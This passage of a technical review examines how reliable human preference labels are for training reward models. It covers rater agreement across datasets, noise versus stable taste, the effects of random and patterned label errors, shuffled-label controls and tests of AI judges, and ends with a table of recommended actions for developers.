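Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, which they attributed to those models' work being easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win. A lopsided win rate would produce some of that pattern even if graders' judgments of individual pieces of work were unrelated. The 70.8% is an average over models, so converting it exactly would require knowing each model's share of ties and weight in the average.

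Patwardhan and colleagues say that the usual chance-corrected measures apply less directly because their scores are ordered. But Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for a tie, so it would suit these data. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that graders may have recognised some models by their style. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect the graders' shared attitude to AI work.

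In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues gave new experts a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They reversed the verdict in 23% of their ratings, judging GPT-5's work better. The first verdict may have swayed these experts, though, because it was stated on the form.

### Expert panels

Expertise doesn't guarantee high agreement. DesignPref's designers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.25, about the same as the researchers and crowdworkers in HH-RLHF. The graphic designers in *TASTE* agreed with one another on about 57.6% of image pairs, or 0.15 after correcting for chance.

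Results for research review are similar. Chance-corrected agreement is between 0.10 and 0.26 for the experts who predicted experimental results for Wen and colleagues. The 75.8% agreement on decisions at NeurIPS 2021 corresponds to about 0.35 if reviewers accepted a quarter of papers. GDPval includes nurses, lawyers and engineers, but its 70.8% figure pools all 44 occupations, so it is weak evidence about medicine.

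Experts may still be better than crowdworkers despite these figures, because their comparisons may have been harder. The app screens in DesignPref, for example, all came from two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The time spent also varied widely. The designers' task was meant to take about 90 minutes for 600 pairs, or about nine seconds per pair.

### How agreement changes with difficulty

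The 2020 summaries allow a clear comparison of easy and hard pairs, because the difficulty depends on where the summaries came from and not on how people voted. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, which set a weaker model's summary against one written by a person. If errors were independent, these rates would imply accuracies of 77% and 89%.

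The 80% agreement calls for the same caution as GDPval's figure, because researchers who simply preferred the human summary 89% of the time would also agree on 80% of pairs. A general preference for one source can't explain the 65% agreement, because both summaries in those pairs came from the same source.

Across the whole dataset, annotators agreed 72% of the time, and using the most common of three labels raised agreement to 77%. If annotators had disagreed only on comparisons where they chose at random, extra votes would not have helped. If every annotator had been right 83% of the time, with independent errors, one annotator would have matched the majority of three others about 78% of the time. Annotators therefore probably tended to favor one response on many of the comparisons they disagreed about.

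In DesignPref, agreement also varied by type of screen. It averaged 72% on forms and 66% to 68% on lists, diallers and search pages, but only 54% to 57% on terms pages, camera screens, media players and login screens. The 600 pairs were split across 20 types, so chance probably exaggerates the extremes. Types with higher agreement also had more "much better" labels (a correlation of 0.77), which suggests that designers agreed more when they saw a clear winner.

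Peng and colleagues also report that 28.5% of comparisons had a pairwise disagreement rate of 96% or more. This can't be the share of designer pairs who disagreed, because even a 10–10 vote puts only 53% of pairs on opposite sides. It probably means 96% of the maximum possible disagreement, which corresponds to a vote of 12–8 or closer. Coin flips would produce votes that close on 74% of comparisons:

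| How 20 designers vote | Comparisons decided by 12–8 or closer |
|---|---|
| All flip coins | 74% |
| Observed in DesignPref | 28.5% |
| All are right 75% of the time, with independent errors | 10% |

The last row would produce about the same overall agreement as the designers showed, but far fewer close votes, so the comparisons must have varied in difficulty. At most about 39% of them (28.5 / 74) can have been ones on which every designer was guessing, and the true share may be much lower.

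The most direct evidence on hard comparisons comes from *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026. Its seven raters agreed 57.6% of the time (204 of 354 pairs of judgments) on 21 comparisons chosen because AI models disagreed about them. They agreed every time (42 of 42) on the controls, but there were only two controls. The 57.6% agreement on the hard comparisons is higher than coin flips would predict (p ≈ 0.01 by Kendall and Babington Smith's test). However, all seven raters apparently saw the two options in each comparison in the same order, so a shared preference for one side could explain part of that agreement.

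*JudgeProfile* then asked the same people about specific qualities of the replies, such as which was warmer or more concise, and agreement rose to 92.8%. The researchers chose the two or three qualities for each pair, however, and may have chosen ones that were unusually easy to judge. In one case, a user wanted help with a message telling a business partner that the user's company would like to draft their contract. All seven raters found one reply warmer and the other more direct, so they had evidently read both, but they split 4–3 on which was better.

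### Noise or real disagreement

Developers of reward models usually treat disagreement between raters as noise. They assume that one output is better, that raters sometimes pick the other by mistake, and that a majority vote removes most of the mistakes. Developers who do this combine several labels into one before training.

Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They looked for comparisons on which raters preferred different replies, leaving out those where every label was a tie or a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed a list of causes from 100 such comparisons in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new ones from each. A comparison could have several causes:

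| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
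| Errors or invented facts in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than errors. In one example, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two replies ran to 356 and 53 words. In another, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server, and the other imitated its command prompt.

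The examples make that plausible, but the method can't establish it. None of the ten categories covers a rater who guessed, misread or clicked the wrong button. The "errors" in the last row are the model's, so the coders couldn't record that a disagreement was noise. They also coded only comparisons on which the raters disagreed. Many pairs of replies differ in length or format, including pairs on which everyone agrees. If 38% of the comparisons the raters agreed on in MultiPref also had a notable difference in length, length would explain little of the disagreement. Coding a sample of those comparisons too, without telling the coders which ones the raters had agreed on, would test this.

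The number of splits doesn't show whether labels on hard comparisons carry signal beyond chance either. Four raters who are each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would split on about 40% of comparisons, ignoring ties.

In 11% of MultiPref's comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one rater significantly preferred one reply and at least one other rater significantly preferred the other. This is a stronger argument for real disagreement, because people who see little difference are less likely to express strong preferences. But raters use these scales very differently, so a strong label may reflect the rater more than the comparison. In DesignPref, one designer called almost 94% of winners "much better", while another did so 0.17% of the time.

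Later studies have found evidence on both sides. In DesignPref, models trained on one designer's labels predicted that designer's choices better than models trained on 20 times as many labels from all the designers. If the designers had differed only through random mistakes, the larger set should have been more useful. The test screens were not in the training data, so the models had learned something about each designer's taste that applied to new designs.

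Peng and colleagues also collected 1,378 written reasons from 13 of the designers for 106 pairs with nearly even votes. Some designers preferred dense layouts and others sparse ones, and they split similarly over dark themes and decorative images. These reasons are weaker evidence than the models' predictions, because the designers saw their earlier choices before explaining them, and Wu's experiment showed that people readily justify choices they never made.

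Dsouza and Kovatchev's results point more towards noise. Their students judged the same replies twice, once by scoring each reply and once by comparing them. Students reversed their own preference between the two formats on 12% of comparisons. Pairs of students favoured opposite replies on 14% of comparisons when scoring and 19% when comparing directly. Students contradicted themselves almost as often as each other, which would not happen if stable differences in taste caused most of the disagreement. Some of the inconsistency may come from the change of format, since no student repeated a task in the same format.

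Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that a pair of students seldom disagreed strongly about the same comparisons in both formats. The correlation between the sizes of their disagreements in the two formats was only 0.2. This low correlation is poor evidence for Dsouza and Kovatchev's conclusion that few comparisons are ambiguous in every format. If 40% of comparisons were obvious and students chose at random on the other 60% in both formats, the correlation between disagreeing in one format and in the other would be 0.29. Two students with firm but opposite tastes would disagree about the same comparisons each time, and the correlation would be much higher.

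Ghafouri and colleagues take a third position. They doubt all three assumptions behind the usual method: that raters have preferences, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Critics such as Zhang and colleagues mostly challenge the last assumption. If a rater has no real preference, the label is neither a mistake about quality nor a minority view that deserves protection.

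Each of the three explanations probably applies to some comparisons, and the share each explains will vary by dataset. Designers choosing between app screens may have more stable tastes than students given deliberately vague instructions to rate "quality".

### Data that would settle it

Noise and stable differences predict different results when researchers collect more than one round of votes:

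| Additional data | If disagreement is mostly noise | If raters have stable differences |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters repeat comparisons | They match their own labels little more often than they match other people's | They match their own labels much more often |
| The same raters share many comparisons | More careful raters agree more with everyone | Groups of raters agree with one another and not with other groups |
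| Models trained on one rater's labels | They predict that rater no better than a model trained on everyone's labels | They predict that rater better, if there are enough labels |
| A clearer version of an ambiguous prompt | Agreement hardly changes | Agreement rises if raters had read the prompt differently, but not if their tastes differ |

Repeated labels from the same rater on the same comparison are the most direct test of whether preference labels carry signal beyond chance, provided that different raters also judge the same comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers to their own questions, so agreement between raters could not be measured and compared with the repeated labels.

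Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement on the 2020 summaries rose to about 95% after the researchers discussed the comparisons. The researchers may have pointed out mistakes to one another, or they may have deferred to whoever was more confident. Asking each researcher to judge the same summaries alone a few weeks later would help show whether the discussion had changed their minds.

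### What public datasets leave out

Many datasets lack the information needed for these tests. Zhu and colleagues note that HPSv2 and HPSv3, two large collections of preferences about images, have only one rater per comparison in their training data. The public release of ImageReward, another such collection, does not identify its raters. Without identities, nobody can tell whether the same people keep disagreeing or one careless rater produced most of the unusual labels.

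Datasets with several labels per comparison have become easier to find. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four in its experiments, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Three to five labels per comparison are enough to estimate agreement, but the annotators may have too few comparisons in common to reveal groups with different tastes.

DesignPref records which designer made each judgment, and all 20 designers judged every pair, but Peng and colleagues had not released the data when *TASTE* appeared in May 2026. The dataset also has no repeat judgments. Having each designer judge 30 pairs a second time would have added 5% to the work. Those 600 repeats would have been enough to measure the designers' consistency to within about 3 percentage points and to show how much of their disagreement came from taste.

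## Training on labels that are mostly noise

Labels that are right only 55% of the time can train a good reward model if there are enough of them and their errors are random. If raters make the same mistakes, a larger dataset only makes the reward model reproduce those mistakes more reliably.

### How many noisy labels replace a perfect one

Write +1 for a label that favours output A and −1 for one that favours output B. If A is better and raters reverse the right answer with probability e, the flip rate, the average label is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e instead of 1. The number of labels needed to detect an average grows with the inverse square of its size, so learning the same thing from noisy labels takes

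1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many as from perfect ones.

| Accuracy | Flip rate, e | Signal left, 1 − 2e | Noisy labels per perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

The factor applies to patterns across many comparisons, which are what a reward model learns. Suppose answers with a worked example are better than answers without one in 60% of comparisons. Perfect labels would favour the worked example 60% of the time, which takes 194 labels to detect, according to the earlier power calculation. Labels that are 55% accurate would favour it only 51% of the time (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45), which takes about 19,600 labels to detect.

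The same squared term applies to panels of voters. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error rate of a panel that weights its members by their accuracy. The bound shrinks exponentially as members join, and a member who is right with probability p adds at least (2p − 1)²/2 to the exponent. One rater who is right 70% of the time therefore contributes about as much as 16 raters who are right 55% of the time. A rater who is right 30% of the time contributes as much as one at 70%, because the weighting reverses their votes. The proof assumes that errors are independent and accuracies are known.

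Random flips also push a reward model's scores closer together. If careful raters would favour A with probability p, a flip rate of e changes that probability to e + (1 − 2e)p. At a flip rate of 30%, a comparison that would have split 95 to 5 splits 68 to 32, and the best-fitting score difference falls from 2.9 to 0.75. The better output still has the higher score, so the model can still rank outputs correctly.

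### Wu's corruption experiments

Wu, who tested whether people notice a swapped choice, also tested how reversed labels affect reward models. He randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained two models on each version: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. The reward margin is the average amount by which the chosen output outscores the rejected one on held-out comparisons. According to curves fitted to the results, this margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

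DeBERTa's figure is close to what the formula for compressed scores predicts. Under that formula, the score difference halves at a flip rate of about 15% for a comparison that would split 95 to 5, and at about 25% for one that is nearly even. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula allows, so it may depend on the curve or on incomplete training.

DeBERTa's accuracy on the held-out labels changed much less than its margin:

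| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy | Test comparisons ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, so the compression does not affect it. The held-out labels are also noisy, so measured accuracy falls less than true accuracy. If 75% of these labels are right and their errors are unrelated to the model's, a 4.5-point fall in measured accuracy corresponds to a 9-point fall in true accuracy.

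The "clean" training labels were noisy too. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of them were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. That is probably too low, because the earlier formula for independent errors gives about 25%. Reversing a wrong label corrects it, so the total error rate is less than the sum of the original error rate and the share of labels reversed. If 25% were wrong at the start, DeBERTa's margin halved when about 33% of all labels were wrong, and Gemma's when about 41% were.

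Wu then used DeBERTa-style reward scores for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

He generated up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used a model to select among them, and scored the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. Scores rose by 0.335 when the selecting model had also been trained on the original labels, and by almost nothing when it had been trained with half the labels reversed. Theory predicts the second result, since labels with a 50% flip rate contain nothing to learn. No people judged the answers, so the 0.335 gain shows only that selection raised the reward model's own scores.

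Even the reward model trained on pure noise gave its selected answers higher scores as N grew. The highest of 64 meaningless numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight, so a rising reward score is no evidence that the labels were informative.

Scores also became more correlated with response length, with the Pearson correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Wu reports 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, and the Pearson correlation at 50% was only 0.15. At 50% corruption the labels are random, so the network can't learn a preference for length from them. Any ordering by length at that level probably comes from the network's initial weights or the training procedure.

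Wu also reversed either the 30% of labels with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing labels on close comparisons nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing labels on clear ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test comparisons differently in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu attributes this to close comparisons supplying most of what a reward model learns. The result is still surprising, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a reversed label on a clear comparison produces a larger gradient on the scores than one on a near tie. The test needs to be repeated on other datasets.

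Reversing every close label simulates raters who are consistently misled on hard comparisons. Raters who guessed on hard comparisons would reverse only about half of those labels, or 15% of the whole dataset.

### When errors follow a pattern

More labels can overcome flipped ones even when flip rates vary between comparisons, provided the rate stays below 50% on every kind of comparison. Where it exceeds 50%, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

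In the earlier example of raters who favour longer answers, 68% of the labels were correct. The longer answer was better 70% of the time, but most raters chose it even when it was worse. A reward model that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would always pick the longer answer, so its accuracy would never exceed 70%. If the labels had the same 32% error rate but the errors were random, a model trained on about eight times as many labels would be roughly as accurate as one trained on perfect labels, and its accuracy could approach 100%.

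Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error in training. They reversed labels in HH-RLHF either at random or selectively, so that shorter responses appeared better. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model, and with Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels:

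| Labels reversed | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

The figures are accuracies on test labels. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one point, while reversing 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve. In both conditions, DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels reversed than with 10%, so individual figures are uncertain by a few points, but the difference between the effects of random and length-dependent errors is much larger than that.

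Dr. DPO fell below chance when the errors depended on length. Discounting labels that fit poorly can help when errors are scattered, but if the errors follow a consistent pattern, the correct labels may be the ones that fit poorly.

Wu describes a scoring bug that caused systematic errors in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

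### Why improvement after training proves little

A language model may improve after preference training even if the labels are uninformative. Training exposes it to new text, and developers often keep the best of several checkpoints. The benchmark may also favor the same superficial feature as the labels, such as length.

A shuffled-label control helps separate these effects. The developer repeats the training with the same outputs, number of steps and rule for choosing a checkpoint, but shuffles the labels. In reinforcement learning, the developer replaces the reward scores with random numbers instead. The developer can credit the labels only with improvement beyond the control's. Unlike the earlier prediction test, this comparison doesn't measure whether a model can predict held-out labels.

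Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, included such a control. They had 251,334 human judgments of everyday actions, such as how harmful an action is, and trained models to represent similarly judged actions in similar ways. These are ratings rather than preference labels, but the same logic applies. The table shows how far training reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers on one benchmark:

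| Model | Reduction with real labels | Reduction with shuffled labels | Shuffled as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.45 points | 2.34 points | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.15 points | 4.36 points | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.33 points | 1.67 points | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.00 points | 1.33 points | 67% |

Without the control, the whole reduction would have appeared to come from the labels. The control still carried some signal, however, because Li and colleagues chose its checkpoints by how well the model's representations matched the real judgments. When they tracked Qwen3-8B through a separate training run, shuffled labels produced no detectable change in attack success (95% confidence interval from a 2-point fall to a 4-point rise).

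The same experiment shows that poor results don't prove labels uninformative either. DPO taught Qwen3-8B to reproduce the human judgments much more accurately, so the labels contained information. But in the tracked run, the training also made the model less safe, raising attack success from 24.5% to 36.6%.

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used random reassignment to separate two effects of preference training. They trained two models on human-written answers from two websites, giving more weight to answers that people had voted for. For each of the four combinations of model and website, they also trained ten controls, randomly reassigning the same weights among the answers to each question.

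All 40 controls became worse at predicting what people write, so that loss came from the unequal weighting and not from the votes. On held-out questions, none of the controls improved as much as the real votes did at favouring the preferred answers. With ten controls per combination, the lowest possible p-value for one combination is 1/11, or about 0.09. If only the two datasets count as independent, the real votes would come first in both by chance about once in 121 attempts. The votes therefore probably contained real information about preferences.

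### More labels, better labels or fewer comparisons

Collecting more votes on each comparison improves accuracy slowly. If five raters are each right 55% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 59% of the time. It takes 21 raters to reach about 68%, and about 270 to reach 95%. Shared errors make the improvement slower or prevent it.

For training, it is usually better to spend money on labeling new comparisons than on repeated votes for the same ones. By the squared measure above, five labels on different comparisons carry 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 units of information, while one majority label from five raters carries 0.19², or about 0.035. Repeated votes are more useful for building a test set or finding out which comparisons are hard.

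A developer who already has several votes on a comparison should train on the vote share instead of reducing it to a winner. Training on this soft label, for example 0.6 after a 3–2 vote, gives the same average loss as training on all five votes separately. Soft labels require no extra votes and preserve the difference between a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote, but they can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

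Dropping hard comparisons can help more than it seems to cost. Imagine that labels are 90% accurate on half of the comparisons and 55% accurate on the other half, and that the same features make an output better in both. The signals are 0.8 and 0.1. For each pair of labels, one from each half, the information available is approximately:

| Treatment of the hard half | Information |
|---|---|
| Equal weight | (0.8 + 0.1)² / 2 = 0.41 |
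| Dropped | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Weighted in proportion to signal | 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65 |

In this example, including the noisy half at equal weight is worse than dropping it, and weighting it carefully is only slightly better than dropping it. But if the hard comparisons depend on something absent from the easy ones, such as a subtle technical error, dropping them removes the only labels a model could learn it from.

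In practice, developers have to identify the unreliable labels first. Cho and colleagues' method makes a small change to the model that reduces its average preference margin, then gives less weight to the comparisons whose margins fall most. When they reversed 20% of labels at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were reversed, and the rest were unaltered.

Cho and colleagues also trained models on subsets of their data. The amount of data mattered far more than how it was selected. Training on the most stable 30% of comparisons gave 62.1% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for a random 30% and 72.4% for a random 70%.

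In May 2026, Li tested reliability weighting on six preference datasets, using more than ten signals, including a rater's English proficiency, signs of fatigue and the consistency of related choices. He reports that weighting individual comparisons had no meaningful effect on any of the six. His table supports this for four, where the average log loss changed by no more than 0.0002, but it lists weighting as harmful for the other two, Chatbot Arena's original data and UltraFeedback.

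Li's threshold for "no meaningful effect" was a change of 0.005 in log loss. That is lenient, because well-calibrated predictions that are right 55% of the time improve on predicting 50% for every comparison by the same amount. The changes in the four datasets were much smaller than the threshold, so the conclusion that there was no meaningful effect holds for them. Li also found that information about each judge's reliability improved predictions. A developer should therefore measure raters' accuracy on gold-labelled comparisons before trying to guess which individual comparisons are unreliable.

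Choosing easier comparisons to train on gives more reliable labels without discarding any. For OpenAI's 2020 summaries, the implied label accuracy is 89% on the easiest pairs and 77% on the hardest, which makes an easy label about twice as informative by the squared measure. However, those easy pairs compare a person's summary with a weaker model's, so a reward model might learn to recognise the source and fail when both outputs come from the same model. Testing whether the training carries over to hard comparisons requires a gold-labelled set of them.

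Giving raters search tools, reference answers or more time can be worth a high price, because raising accuracy from 55% to 65% makes each label worth nine times as much. The developer should test any such aid against gold labels, since giving raters the same AI advice can make them agree more without making them more accurate.

Measured outcomes are the best remedy when raters lack expertise, but the time they take varies enormously. A program's hidden tests may run in seconds. Each unpublished idea in Wen and colleagues' study took 103 hours to implement, while an expert's label took nine minutes. If experts were 55% accurate and their errors were random, 100 labels would replace one perfect label and take 15 hours. If experts are 50% accurate, or share their errors, no number of labels will be enough.

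### Replacing raters with a model

AI judges are cheap and fast, but comparing them with noisy human raters can make a poor judge look adequate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people. Because the model is cheaper, it can do slightly worse than the person and still win. At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets.

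The test is easier to pass when people disagree with one another. A model that picks at random matches each person half the time. If people match one another 90% of the time, the model trails them by 40 points and fails. If they match one another 60% of the time, it trails by 10 points, which is within the 20-point allowance recommended for comparisons with experts. With that allowance, a random model passes whenever human agreement is below 70%.

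If three people agreed only 57.6% of the time, as the designers in *TASTE* did, a coin-flipping model would win each of the three contests against them about 75% of the time with 100 comparisons, and almost always with 500. More data makes the problem worse because it gives the test more power to confirm that the model is within the allowance.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) recognised this problem in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, a company's report on its own search product. Three biomedical experts and two AI judges checked whether answers stated a set of required claims. Both AI judges beat all three experts, but the experts' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.53. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided in advance to require at least 0.80, so they did not conclude that either judge was adequate.

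A developer can check the test by also running it on a judge that chooses by coin flip. If that judge passes too, the test can't distinguish a competent model from a useless one on those data, and the developer needs gold labels.

Combining many AI judges doesn't remove that need. Li recommends keeping weak judges on a panel and using gold labels to correct its combined probability. On one benchmark, the correction apparently raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. Rescaling a single score can't add information that the judges lacked, but it could produce this result if the better output almost always had the same name in the data, because the correction would learn to pick that name. Anyone repeating the study should assign the names at random.

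### From test results to action

The right action depends on the combination of results. If the labels appear to carry no signal, the developer should confirm this with an equivalence test before acting on it.

| Test results | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats and agreement are both equivalent to chance | Raters are guessing, or the outputs are nearly tied | Leave these labels out of training. Allow ties, and try aids or measured outcomes if the difference matters |
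| Raters repeat their labels but disagree with one another | They have different values or read the question differently | Clarify the instructions and test again. If disagreement remains, keep rater identities and vote shares, and decide openly whose preferences should count |
| Raters agree, but accuracy is at or below 50% | They share a shortcut, a misconception or a source of advice | Do not buy more votes. Find the cause and relabel with measured outcomes. Reverse labels only after a second gold set confirms the error |
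| Accuracy is 55% to 65%, with no sign of shared errors | The signal is weak but usable | Collect many more comparisons, use soft labels and weight raters by measured accuracy |
| Accuracy is high on easy comparisons and near chance on hard ones | Raters' skill runs out | Train on the easy comparisons and check the result on hard ones with gold labels |
| Raters agree beyond chance, but there are no gold labels | They may share either knowledge or mistakes | Get gold labels for about 200 comparisons to detect 60% accuracy, or 800 to detect 55% |
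| Neither a signal nor its absence is established | The study is too small | Collect more data before keeping or discarding the labels |
| Training on shuffled labels helps as much as training on real ones | The improvement comes from something else in the training | Do not pay for more of these labels on the strength of that improvement |
| An AI judge passes against a panel that barely agrees | The panel sets too low a standard | Test the judge on gold labels before replacing anyone |
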